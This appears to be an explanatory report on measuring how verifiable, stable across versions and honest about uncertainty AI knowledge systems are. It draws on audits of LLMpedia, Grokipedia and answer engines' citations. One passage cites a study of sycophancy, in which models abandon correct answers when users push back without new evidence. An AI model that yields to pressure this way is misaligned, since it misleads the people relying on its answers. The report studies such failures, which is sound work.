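# Measuring the factual stability and disclosed uncertainty of AI knowledge systems

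## What the three measurements are and why accuracy does not cover them

An AI knowledge system is any system that gives people factual statements written by a language model. People use these systems much as they use a search engine or an encyclopedia. They ask when a treaty took effect or how a drug works, and they treat the answers as information about the world. Testers usually judge such a system by its accuracy, which is the share of a set of questions it answers correctly according to an answer key.

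Accuracy does not measure whether an outsider can check a system's answers, whether those answers change between versions even though the facts have not, or whether the system discloses its uncertainty when an answer is doubtful. The unit for all three measurements is the claim, a single factual statement small enough to be true or false as a whole. A version is the state of a system or article at a stated time, whether or not the operator gives it a number.

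### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot without search answers from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call the knowledge held in the weights "parametric knowledge" in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. An answer of this kind is not drawn from a page that the reader can open.

An answer engine searches the web, puts the pages it finds into a model's input, and has the model write an answer from them, usually with links. Its answers can change because the model changed, the search returned different pages, or somebody edited the pages.

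The remaining kind is the stored article, and the main example is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia built on xAI's Grok models. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that readers can suggest corrections for review but cannot edit the text. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) uses a snapshot from the first week after the launch on 27 October 2025. It has 874,955 pages, about one in twenty of them empty. In *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis found that much of the content was highly derivative of Wikipedia but had very different citations, including many more to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as unreliable. So two encyclopedias can make nearly the same claims but give readers quite different evidence for them.

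All of these systems involve chance. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this step, called sampling, the same question can get different answers within a minute. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) explains why answers about some facts vary more than others. The probability concentrates on one answer if training covered the fact, but otherwise it spreads across several, and repeated draws then disagree.

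*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives a small example from Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. When asked whether Deir Huwayt lies south of Qabu Shamsiyah, the model was right eight times out of ten, but with the two place names swapped, it was right three times out of ten. A tester who asked once before an update and once after it could easily mistake this variation for a change in the model. In a stored encyclopedia, the answer is sampled when the model writes the article, and every reader then sees the same result.

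### The three properties

Verifiability is the degree to which an outsider can check a claim against evidence that anyone can find and read. A false claim can still be highly verifiable, such as a wrong date with a link to the page that disproves it. Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to go beyond links and lay out the evidence for a conclusion and the conditions under which it would no longer hold, so that critics can challenge specific points.

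Stability is the absence of unjustified drift, meaning changes in claims that are not justified by changes in the world or in the evidence. The exact definition depends on the table below.

Uncertainty disclosure concerns faithfulness, which is the match between how certain a claim sounds to a reader and how certain the system's behaviour shows it to be. How certain the claim sounds is its decisiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detectable uncertainty is doubt that a tester can estimate from the system's behaviour, for example from disagreement among repeated answers. Calibration instead compares stated confidence with how often the claims are correct.

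Suppose a tester asks an answer engine for the population of a medieval city twenty times in January. Fourteen answers give 50,000 and six give 80,000, and each links to a readable history that supports its figure. The tester asks twenty more times in June, after an update, and the split is the same. The claims are verifiable and have not drifted, but the engine fails on disclosure because all forty answers state their figure without qualification, and someone who asks only once has no indication that the other figure exists.

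### Which changes count against a system

A change in a claim means little until somebody has established whether the fact changed too.

| | The claim changed | The claim did not change |
|---|---|---|
| The fact changed | Justified update | Stale claim |
| The fact did not change | Unjustified drift | Stable claim |

The election of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025 illustrates the top row. A chatbot that named Francis as pope in March 2025 and Leo in June made a justified update, while an article that still names Francis as the current pope contains a stale claim. Marchal and colleagues use the same election to show that a system that updates the pope's name should also revise the facts that depend on it, such as the Catholic Church's views on certain issues. Stale claims are likely to survive among those dependent facts because people rarely think to check them.

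A real update provides an example of the bottom row. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases of open models. When asked which animal is the loudest on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered the blue whale, which matches the answer key, but its successor Qwen3 answered the howler monkey. The facts had not changed between the releases. The claim would have been stable if both releases had answered "blue whale" or if both had answered "howler monkey", because the table records whether an answer changes, not whether it is true.

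Two kinds of change do not fit the table. The first is the correction of an error. If the animals had come in the opposite order, the claim would have improved while the fact stayed the same, but the change would still have counted as drift. The second is a revision that follows a change in the evidence. Suppose historians re-examine burial records and halve their estimate of the deaths in a plague. The number of people who died has not changed, but an encyclopedia that keeps the old estimate no longer matches the evidence. Unjustified drift is therefore narrower than the bottom-left cell. It is a change in a claim between versions when neither the fact nor the evidence has changed and the earlier claim was not an error.

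Without those exceptions, an operator's safest course would be to freeze every claim, including the mistaken ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) addresses a similar problem within a single conversation by measuring two things separately. One is how often a model abandons an initially correct answer when a user pushes back without new information. The other is how often it corrects an initially wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Suppressing the first behavior can impair the second, as the title states. A single rate of changed answers would combine the two. The same applies between versions, where the pressure to change comes from retraining instead of from a user.

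### What accuracy hides

Sheng and Lu write that developers' releases are judged "almost entirely by average accuracy". The trouble with this is arithmetical. Let *a* be the share of questions that go from right to wrong between two versions, and *b* the share that go from wrong to right. Then

change in accuracy = *b* − *a*

churn = *a* + *b*

If ten answers in a hundred change from right to wrong and another ten change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the results have changed. Even churn undercounts changed answers, because it does not include cases where one wrong answer replaces another.

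*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in compressed models, which developers shrink to reduce running costs, for example by storing the weights at lower precision. Accuracy stayed close to the original model's while individual answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined public records of individual answers to see how common this pattern is. Across 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its baseline, median churn was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The sample consists of whatever records people happened to publish. Compression also differs from a new release, but it is relevant because an operator can switch to a compressed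 model without announcing it, which would be a silent update.

The best evidence here on actual releases comes from *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each model every question ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with reliably better results on 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse results on 12.7%. A user who saw only the overall scores would not know that Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics, or that Qwen 3 did worse than Qwen 2.5 in law.

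"Reliably" has a technical meaning in that study. Cacioli borrowed an index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to tell whether a patient's change exceeds measurement error:

index = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / *S*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers under the old and new version, and *S* is the standard error of the difference, estimated once for each pair of models. A change counts when the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the Llama pair *S* is 0.085, so a move from five correct answers in ten to seven counts. This threshold is lenient, because a model with an unchanging 50% chance of getting a question right would show a gap of two or more between two sets of ten about half the time. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, and Cacioli's own test with shuffled version labels could not rule out chance for the number of Qwen questions that got worse. But about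 70% of the Llama changes were of four answers in ten or more, and it is hard to attribute all of the movement in both directions to chance.

Even when an update makes a model more accurate, some answers that were right can become wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024), which presents a training method for making updates more compatible with earlier versions, notes that the rate of such changes is guaranteed to be zero only at 100% accuracy.

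A claim can also be perfectly stable and false. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for errors that a model repeats every time. They took a wrong answer, drew fifteen more answers to the same question and called the error self-consistent if all sixteen meant the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama models they tested on science and trivia questions, errors that varied from draw to draw were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. Self-consistent errors complicate measuring disclosure as well as stability, because a system that gives the same wrong answer sixteen times shows no disagreement for a tester to detect.

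Zheng and colleagues build that worry into a score. They want a model to be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong, so they calculate

(share right × consistency when right) − (share wrong × consistency when wrong)

Two models with the same accuracy can have different scores. Suppose both are right on 70% of questions and wrong on 30%, with a consistency of 0.9 on their right answers. If the first also has a consistency of 0.9 on its wrong answers, it scores 0.63 − 0.27 = 0.36. If the second has a consistency of only 0.3 on its wrong answers, it scores 0.63 − 0.09 = 0.54.

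Accuracy is also a weaker measure when facts change. Marchal and colleagues point out that current factuality benchmarks mostly draw on static collections of text. Scoring against an outdated answer key penalizes justified updates and rewards stale claims. Even an up-to-date key doesn't record whether a reader could have checked the answer or how certain it sounded.

### The demand for stability and its limits

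The Trusted Educational AI Standard (*TEAS*; Syed, 2026), a January 2026 proposal for schools, explicitly requires factual stability. Questions about foundational knowledge that have the same meaning must get "functionally identical" responses, whatever the phrasing, session or system version. A student who asks for Newton's second law today and for an explanation of F=ma tomorrow should get the same core explanation, and updating the system should not change the steps it gives for the Krebs cycle. Where a discipline has not settled a question, the system should mark its answer as provisional. *TEAS* also requires content to be traceable to authoritative sources, so it includes all three properties in some form, along with requirements for independent auditing and good teaching.

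This norm is clear, but a way to measure it barely exists yet. Syed acknowledges that the standard defines what trustworthiness requires without saying how to measure compliance. The accompanying trial asked four models five questions and did not test stability across sessions. Instead, it measured whether the models followed a required output format, which is a poor proxy for stability because a model can follow the format perfectly and still state a different fact each time. Syed founded the company whose software supported the best-scoring model, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper.

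Syed compared policy checklists, teaching frameworks, technical metrics and vendor guidelines and found none that covered all the requirements. A broader search of the literature up to October 2026 found no accepted standard that combines scores for verifiability, unjustified drift and uncertainty disclosure. The formula from Zheng and colleagues covers part of this, but it measures consistency within one version, not how certain an answer sounds. Anyone who wants all three scores has to assemble them from separate research on fact-checking, model updates and uncertainty estimation.

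Consistent answers need not have the same wording. Zheng and colleagues call it "overly rigid" to expect a language model always to be consistent, given that it works by probabilities. Marchal and colleagues see real benefits in systems that adapt explanations to the learner and adjust the complexity of information as they go. A ten-year-old and an engineer, for example, should get different explanations of bridges. These objections are right about wording, but Syed's "functionally identical" already allows wording to vary, since two answers can share no sentence and still make the same claims.

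Differences in depth are mostly harmless too. A short answer that leaves out a claim doesn't contradict it, although leaving out a qualifier such as "by one disputed estimate" makes the remaining claim stronger. Differences in emphasis are harder to detect. Two versions of a politician's biography can contain the same forty claims, but one mentions an acquittal on fraud charges in the first line and the other in the last. Readers would come away with different impressions, yet comparing the claims would show no drift.

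## Splitting answers into claims and checking whether each can be verified

An encyclopedia article usually mixes correct facts with mistakes and sentences that nobody could check, so a single verdict on the whole article isn't much use. Testers split the text into claims, look for evidence on each one and give each its own verdict. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used this method in *LLMpedia* to audit an encyclopedia that language models had written from memory, and they published the prompts so readers can follow each step.

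### From text to claims

Suppose an AI encyclopedia contains this invented passage:

> Engineers completed the Velisk Dam in 1964, and in 2019 its reservoir could hold 340 million cubic metres of water. It probably displaced about 9,000 people, a shameful chapter in the valley's history.

The first step is to split the answer into claims. Saeed and Razniewski's prompt asks for one relationship per claim, and the first sentence has two, the completion year and the capacity. If a tester left them together and only the year was wrong, the tester would mark the correct capacity wrong too.

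Each claim then has to make sense on its own. A reader who sees only "It probably displaced about 9,000 people" has nothing to search for, so the tester replaces "it" with the name. This takes some judgment, since "it" could grammatically refer to the reservoir.

The tester drops opinions, such as "a shameful chapter", because no evidence could settle them. The tester also drops instructions, such as "book a tour in advance".

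The word "probably" needs more care. Saeed and Razniewski tell the model that extracts claims to skip hedged language. That is reasonable for measuring what a model asserts outright, but it would ruin an audit that also scores uncertainty disclosure, because it throws away the sentences in which the system disclosed some. It is better to keep the claim and store the hedge separately:

| Subject | Relation | Value | Date | Hedge |
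|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velisk Dam | year of completion | 1964 | – | none |
| Velisk Dam reservoir | capacity | 340 million m³ | 2019 | none |
| Velisk Dam | people displaced | about 9,000 | – | "probably" |

"About" stays with the value because it widens the range of figures that would count as right, while "probably" expresses how sure the writer is. The date field records when the value held. Reservoirs lose capacity as silt builds up, so 340 million could be right for 2019 and wrong today. The relation also matters, since an opening date of 1966 does not contradict a completion date of 1964. The same fields later help match claims across versions and score hedges.

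*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, separates numeric claims, which a reader can check against a figure or date, from descriptive ones. All three dam claims are numeric, whereas "the dam complies with current safety rules" would be descriptive. It makes sense to report the two kinds separately, because a wrong number is usually easier to contradict than a loose description.

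### Evidence and the three verdicts

Saeed and Razniewski then search for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article doesn't influence the results. If a tester searched for "the Velisk Dam displaced about 9,000 people", the top results might be copies of the article or pages that repeat it. Starting from the article's footnotes has a similar flaw, because the system that wrote the article also chose them. Saeed and Razniewski also exclude Wikipedia, social media and the answer engine Perplexity from their web searches.

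The drawback of this approach is that searching for the name mostly finds general pages. The number of displaced residents might appear only in a regional history that a search for "Velisk Dam" doesn't return.

Suppose the search finds the water authority's page on the dam, which gives 1966 as the year of completion and 340 million cubic metres as the capacity in 2019, but doesn't mention displaced residents. The claimed year is then refuted, the capacity is supported, and the evidence on displacement is insufficient. In Saeed and Razniewski's prompt, "refuted" requires a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim, so a missing fact never counts as a refutation. If the judge's explanation of a refuted verdict contains a phrase such as "does not mention", their software changes the verdict to insufficient. It changed 2.3% of refuted verdicts this way.

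If *s*, *r* and *u* are the numbers of supported, refuted and insufficient claims, and *N* is their total, then

supported share = *s* / *N*

precision = *s* / (*s* + *r*)

verifiable share = (*s* + *r*) / *N*

Saeed and Razniewski use the first two formulas. The third also counts refuted claims, since a false claim can be verifiable too. The dam passage has a supported share of one third, a precision of one half, and a verifiable share of two thirds.

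With only two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", the wrong year and the undocumented displacement figure would get the same verdict, even though they need different repairs. An editor should correct the year, but the displacement figure may be accurate and need only a source.

According to Saeed and Razniewski, FActScore introduced the method in 2023, with two verdicts and Wikipedia as the only evidence. In 2024, SAFE extended the search for evidence to Google, and VeriScore restricted the test to verifiable claims and added a third verdict. VeriFastScore (2025) combined the steps into one for speed but went back to two verdicts.

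*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses VeriScore to prepare training data for a model that states its confidence in each claim. The target confidence is above 0.8 when VeriScore supports a claim, near 0 when it doesn't, and about 0.5 when the evidence is inconclusive. The middle target is possible because VeriScore has a third verdict for inconclusive evidence.

### The LLMpedia audit

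Saeed and Razniewski had three models write articles without search. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about a million, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, wrote about the subjects linked from it, and kept following the links in each new article. The models' own links therefore determined the subjects, whereas an ordinary benchmark covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. In collections of 120,000 articles from each model, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three.

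Checking 1.3 million articles would cost too much, so the audit covers a sample. Saeed and Razniewski's companion paper *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports that the public part of the audit covers 2,010 subjects and 20,092 claims, or about ten per article. The evidence for 1,277 subjects came from Wikipedia. For the other 733, it came from a curated list of 133 websites, such as encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news organizations. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, another small OpenAI model. Anyone can open an audited article on the project's site and see the verdict on each claim next to the evidence.

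The main results concern GPT-5-mini, and the headline shares come from a random sample of its articles, not from all 20,092 claims:

| Articles checked | Evidence | Subjects with usable evidence | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample | curated sites | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
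| Subjects absent from Wikipedia | curated sites | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |
| One link from the start | Wikipedia | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Six links from the start | Wikipedia | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Readers can check a smaller share of the claims about subjects further from the starting article, but the share refuted never rises above 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the evidence doesn't cover everything the model has learned about obscure subjects, and that the model doesn't make more false claims about them.

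The data seem unable to show this, because a judge can refute a claim only if the evidence covers it, and coverage drops sharply as the subjects become more obscure. The companion paper is more careful and says that claims with insufficient evidence may be either real knowledge or plausible invention. Even if every verdict is right, the share of GPT-5-mini's claims that are correct could therefore be anywhere from 68.4% to nearly 99%. This also weakens the paper's comparison with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which leading models score above 90%, because the gap of more than 21 points comes mostly from claims that nobody has shown to be wrong.

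The number of claims rated insufficient depends a lot on which sources the tester checks. In GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six undecided. The curated sites then supported five of those six.

The table also excludes subjects without usable evidence, which raises the supported shares. If the 221 subjects in the random sample for which the curated sites had nothing usable were counted as entirely unverifiable, the supported share in that row would fall from 56.5% to about 44%.

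The other two models show the same pattern. On subjects that all three covered, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek's and 79.1% of Llama's. On subjects from each model's own collection, the shares fell to 78.6%, 77.6% and 64.5%, but precision fell by at most 1.1 points. Precision alone therefore gives little sign that these articles were much harder to check.

### Errors in judging and splitting

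Saeed and Razniewski had a human annotator review 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The annotator agreed with 87.9% of the supported verdicts, 81.8% of the refuted ones and 93.9% of the insufficient ones. These rates are probably slightly inflated, because the annotator saw the judge's verdict and had to say whether it was right, which makes it easier to agree.

The published numbers are also not fully consistent. The annotator reportedly agreed with 81.8% of 33 refuted verdicts, which is 27 claims, but in the paper's totals the annotator classed only 24 claims as refuted. A smaller check on the curated sites used ten verdicts of each kind, so agreement for each kind should be a multiple of 10%, but the reported figure for supported verdicts is 93.3%.

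Even at face value, the errors are large compared with the 1.2% of claims that were refuted. The annotator rejected four of the 33 supported verdicts. If the same proportion held in the random sample, about 8% of all claims would be wrongly marked "supported", roughly seven times the refuted share. Four verdicts are too few for a reliable estimate, but they are enough to show that 1.2% shouldn't be read as the share of false claims.

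Saeed and Razniewski reply that the errors largely cancel out in the totals, because the annotator also moved some claims into the supported group, which ended up with 37 claims instead of 33. But their sample contained equal numbers of each verdict. In the real audit, supported claims outnumber refuted ones by more than fifty to one, so there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel there too.

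None of this covers mistakes in splitting, because the annotator started from claims that the model had already extracted. If the model had turned the dam's capacity "in 2019" into its capacity today, the annotator would have been checking a claim that wasn't in the article. To measure the error rate for splitting, a tester needs people to split some passages by hand, then has to count the claims that the software missed, merged or altered. LLMpedia's extraction prompt also asks for at most ten claims per article. GPT-5-mini's articles average 885 words, so the extracting model omits much of their content, and what gets left out depends on its selection.

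Claim-by-claim checking can also miss framing. When Saeed and Razniewski told the models to write as a left-leaning, neutral or conservative author, the vocabulary on contested topics shifted in the expected directions. For example, the left-leaning articles on Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia used words such as "plunder" and "dispossession" more often. But precision differed by no more than 3.6 points between any two personas.

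### Whether the citations support the claims

So far the tester has ignored the article's own links. Checking them is a separate job, and there are two standard measures for it:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits them to Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 work on generative search engines, which found that these systems often made claims that their cited sources did not support.

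Suppose an answer engine produces the dam passage with three links. Two go to tourism sites that both give 1964 as the completion year. The third, placed after the capacity figure, leads to a news story that doesn't mention that figure. The displacement claim has no link. Citation recall is one third and citation precision is two thirds.

| Claim | Independent evidence | The engine's own citations |
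|---|---|---|
| Completed in 1964 | refuted | two links, both support it |
| Held 340 million m³ in 2019 | supported | one link, does not support it |
| Probably displaced about 9,000 | insufficient | none |

The engine's wrong claim is supported by the source it cites, while its correct claim is badly cited. Citation support and factual accuracy therefore need separate checks, since an answer can accurately repeat a bad source or attach a useless citation to a true claim.

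Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the units vary. If a tester counted whole sentences instead of claims, citation recall for the dam passage would be zero, since neither sentence is fully supported. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) measures the share of cited documents that support their claims, so a page cited for nine claims counts the same as a page cited for one.

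The word "hallucination" causes similar trouble. LLMpedia uses it in one table for refuted claims, while Haque and colleagues use it for claims that don't appear in the cited source, some of which may well be true.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest recent test of citations in answer engines, *DeepTRACE*. They collected answers from the public websites of ChatGPT, Perplexity, You.com and Bing, and from "deep research" tools, which run many searches and then write a long report. They split each answer into statements and filled in two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other records which sources support it, as judged by a language model that has read them. Comparing the grids shows which citations are wrong and where the answer didn't cite a source that would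 have supported a statement.

Citation accuracy, the study's counterpart to citation precision, ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The share of statements that none of the listed sources supported was 74.6% for You.com's deep research tool and 97.5% for Perplexity's. Systems that listed many links often left them uncited, which can make an answer look better supported than it is.

These numbers should be read with some caution. The study uses about 80,000 support checks made by the judge. Two annotators repeated 100 of them by hand, and the correlation between their labels and the judge's was 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

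Perplexity's result conflicts with one in *O-Researcher* (2026), a paper by developers of a competing system, which reports a citation recall of 99.0% and a citation precision of 30.6% for Perplexity's deep research tool on 100 tasks. If recall there meant full support, this would be almost the opposite of what Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the 99.0% counts every statement with a citation, whether or not the source supports it, though the tasks and product version may also have differed. The same comparison gives a precision of 33.5% for OpenAI's o3-based tool and 51.5% for the developers' own system. Because the developers ran the comparison themselves, their system's lead calls for some caution.

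Both studies found low precision, meaning that a large share of the links don't support the statements they're attached to. Vendors have since replaced several of the models, so the exact rates may be out of date. A single run is also a weak basis for ranking systems. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* points out that earlier work on citation quality never tested whether a system cites the same sources when asked the same question again.

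### What Grokipedia cites

A citation can support its claim even if few people would trust the source. The studies of Grokipedia mostly examine how trustworthy its sources are, comparing the kinds it cites with those Wikipedia cites.

Triedman and Mantzarlis examined almost all of Grokipedia as it stood at launch. They compared its citations with Wikipedia's, using Wikipedia editors' ratings of commonly discussed sources. Sources rated "generally unreliable" made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's, while those rated "generally reliable" made up 7.7% and 12.7%, respectively. Blacklisted sources were rare on both, at 0.1% and 0.04%.

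The contrast was sharper in articles without a notice that the text came from Wikipedia. Of these, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Part of that gap must come from length, since a longer article with more citations has more chances to cite a blacklisted source.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar result when they repeated the comparison without the list drawn up by Wikipedia's editors, which could favour Wikipedia. They used quality scores that other researchers had built from several expert ratings of news sites. Sources scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Neither the list nor the scores cover most of the sources that the two encyclopedias cite.

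*Epistemic Substitution* sorts sources by type instead of quality. It compares 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts as of September 2026. Wikipedia had 34.0 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia had 21.8. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and academic sources nearly 27%, for a combined 70.1%. On Grokipedia, news made up 30.9% and academic sources about 10%. The share of user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was almost five times as high on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

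The two studies seem to disagree about academic sources, probably because they count them differently. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* classifies the cited work itself rather than its domain. About a tenth of the Wikipedia citations in that study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and others cite a book without any link. These books are often scholarly works, which a count of domains misses.

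The studies also differ on the number of citations. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had almost twice as many as Wikipedia over the articles they compared. But Grokipedia's articles are much longer, and *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) found that they had significantly fewer references per word across 17,790 pairs of heavily edited articles. It also found that, among the articles that differed most from Wikipedia's, the news media Grokipedia cited were often further to the right than those Wikipedia cited, mainly in history, religion, literature and art.

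Grokipedia also cites its own model's output, which is a more direct problem for verifiability. At launch, Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to X users' conversations with the Grok chatbot. One of these conversations, cited for a sentence about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. By September 2026, *Epistemic Substitution* had counted 269 citations of Grokipedia itself, in 29 of its 1,000 articles. A reader who follows such a link finds text from the same family of models that wrote the article. The linked page may well contain the claim, in which case the citation would pass a precision test, but it adds no independent evidence.

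None of these comparisons tests whether the sources support the claims. The closest evidence comes from Saeed and Razniewski, who had GPT-5-mini write articles on 1,000 subjects with heavily edited Wikipedia pages. They checked up to ten claims from each article and ten from Grokipedia's version. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims and refuted 0.8%, while it supported 79.1% of Grokipedia's and refuted 1.8%. The gap in support was smaller on the curated sites, which supported 76.3% of GPT-5-mini's claims and 73.4% of Grokipedia's.

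GPT-5-mini wrote its articles from memory, whereas Grokipedia's articles on similar subjects have about 250 citations each. So a long list of references doesn't guarantee that outsiders can confirm more of the claims. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long, and claims from a longer article may concern finer details that general reference works leave out.

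### When a cited page changes or disappears

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in answers from ten models and research tools. Between 5% and 18% did not work. Because a dead address may once have been valid, they looked for each one in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed. If not, they assumed that the model had invented the address. They classed 3% to 13% of all addresses as invented, depending on the system.

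The causes of dead addresses differed a good deal between systems. For OpenAI's deep research tool, 10.1% of the addresses were dead, but about two thirds of those pages had once existed. For Google's tool, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18.5% were dead, and the archive had no record of most of them. The archive had no record of any dead address from four OpenAI models with ordinary search. An operator can reduce citations of pages that have disappeared by refreshing its search index, but that won't stop a model from making up addresses.

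Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented addresses lower bounds, but their footnote gives a reason to doubt this. The archive has never visited some real pages, and any of those that are now dead count as invented. The figures for once-live pages may include pages that disappeared after the answer appeared, which would not be the system's fault, because Rao and colleagues used answers that somebody else had collected earlier.

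A second test covered 168,021 web addresses from newer models. Overall, 8.2% were dead, with rates from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks web addresses and let them revise their answers, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the tool checks only that a page exists, so a model could replace a dead link with a live page unrelated to the claim. Testers should therefore measure citation precision again after the links are revised.

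A live page whose content has changed is harder to detect. Suppose the encyclopedia cites the water authority for the dam's capacity in 2019, and the authority later replaces that figure after a new survey. The claim about 2019 is still true and the link still works, but readers can no longer use it to confirm the claim. A paywall can also prevent readers from checking a source. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues couldn't read about 15% of the source pages in their study because the pages were paywalled or gone.

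Saving the relevant passage, with the date, when a claim is checked lets a later audit judge the claim against both the saved copy and the live page. If the saved copy supports the claim but the live page no longer covers it, the support was lost because the page changed, not because the claim did. The copy has to be public, for example in a web archive, so that outsiders can check the claim too. Comparing page hashes can show which pages have changed and need to be read again.

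If the live page now contradicts the claim, the tester can't attribute the contradiction to decay. The authority may have corrected an old mistake, or the reservoir may actually hold less water than before.

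## Deciding whether the underlying fact has changed

Suppose an AI encyclopedia gives a country's population as 11 million in March and 12 million in September. The population may have grown, demographers may have revised their estimate, or the March figure may have been a mistake. The tester has to rule out all three explanations before calling the change unjustified drift.

### The decision procedure

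The procedure takes one changed claim and the dates of the two versions. It assumes the tester has already repeated the question often enough to rule out chance.

1. Check that the two claims conflict. If one version gives a reservoir's capacity for 2019 and the next gives it for 2025, both can be true.
2. Judge the earlier claim by the facts and evidence of its own date. If it was wrong then, the change is a correction when the new claim is right, and a new error when it isn't.
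3. Find out whether the fact changed between the two dates. If it did and the new claim matches it, the change is a justified update.
4. Find out whether the evidence changed. If it did and the new claim follows it, the change is a justified revision.
5. If neither the fact nor the evidence changed, record unjustified drift.

If a claim changed along with the fact or the evidence, but to a wrong value, it is a failed update and belongs in the accuracy score. If the tester can't answer a question that the verdict depends on, the verdict is "cannot be determined".

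Dates matter when classifying a changed answer. A chatbot that still named Francis as pope in June 2025 and named Leo XIV in September corrected a stale claim, although the pope didn't change between those months. If a later version named Francis again, perhaps because the operator had switched to a model with older training data, that would be unjustified drift.

Testers should report the undetermined cases instead of dropping them. Suppose that out of 100 changed claims, 60 have a good explanation, 15 are unjustified drift and 25 can't be determined. The true share of unjustified drift is then between 15% and 40%. Dropping the 25 would give 20% (15 of 75), which assumes that unjustified drift is as common among the undetermined cases as among the rest.

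### Questions with fixed answers

The easiest way to rule out a change in the world is to ask about facts that can't change. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, looked for such facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They describe chemical compounds and biological groups such as species, together about 5.5% of its entries, as "virtually fully stable". A person's birthplace doesn't change either, and facts about dead people or dissolved companies rarely do.

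The evidence about a fixed fact can still change. In the 1980s, for example, biographers learned from newly discovered letters that Einstein had had a daughter.

Fixed facts are also a narrow sample of what people ask about. A system could give stable answers about chemistry while its answers about living politicians drift. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) therefore sorts questions by how often their answers are expected to change and whether that rate is steady. A study of language models during the 2024 US election also split its questions by time-dependence. Reporting drift separately for each group prevents stable answers to the easy questions from masking drift in the others.

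Many answers that would otherwise change stay the same if the question includes a date. "Who was pope on 1 March 2025?" will always have the same answer. The date should be a specific day, because a year can be ambiguous. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025), which pairs questions with dated copies of Wikipedia pages, gives the example "Which team did LeBron James play for in 2014?" James left the Miami Heat for the Cleveland Cavaliers that July, so both teams are correct answers.

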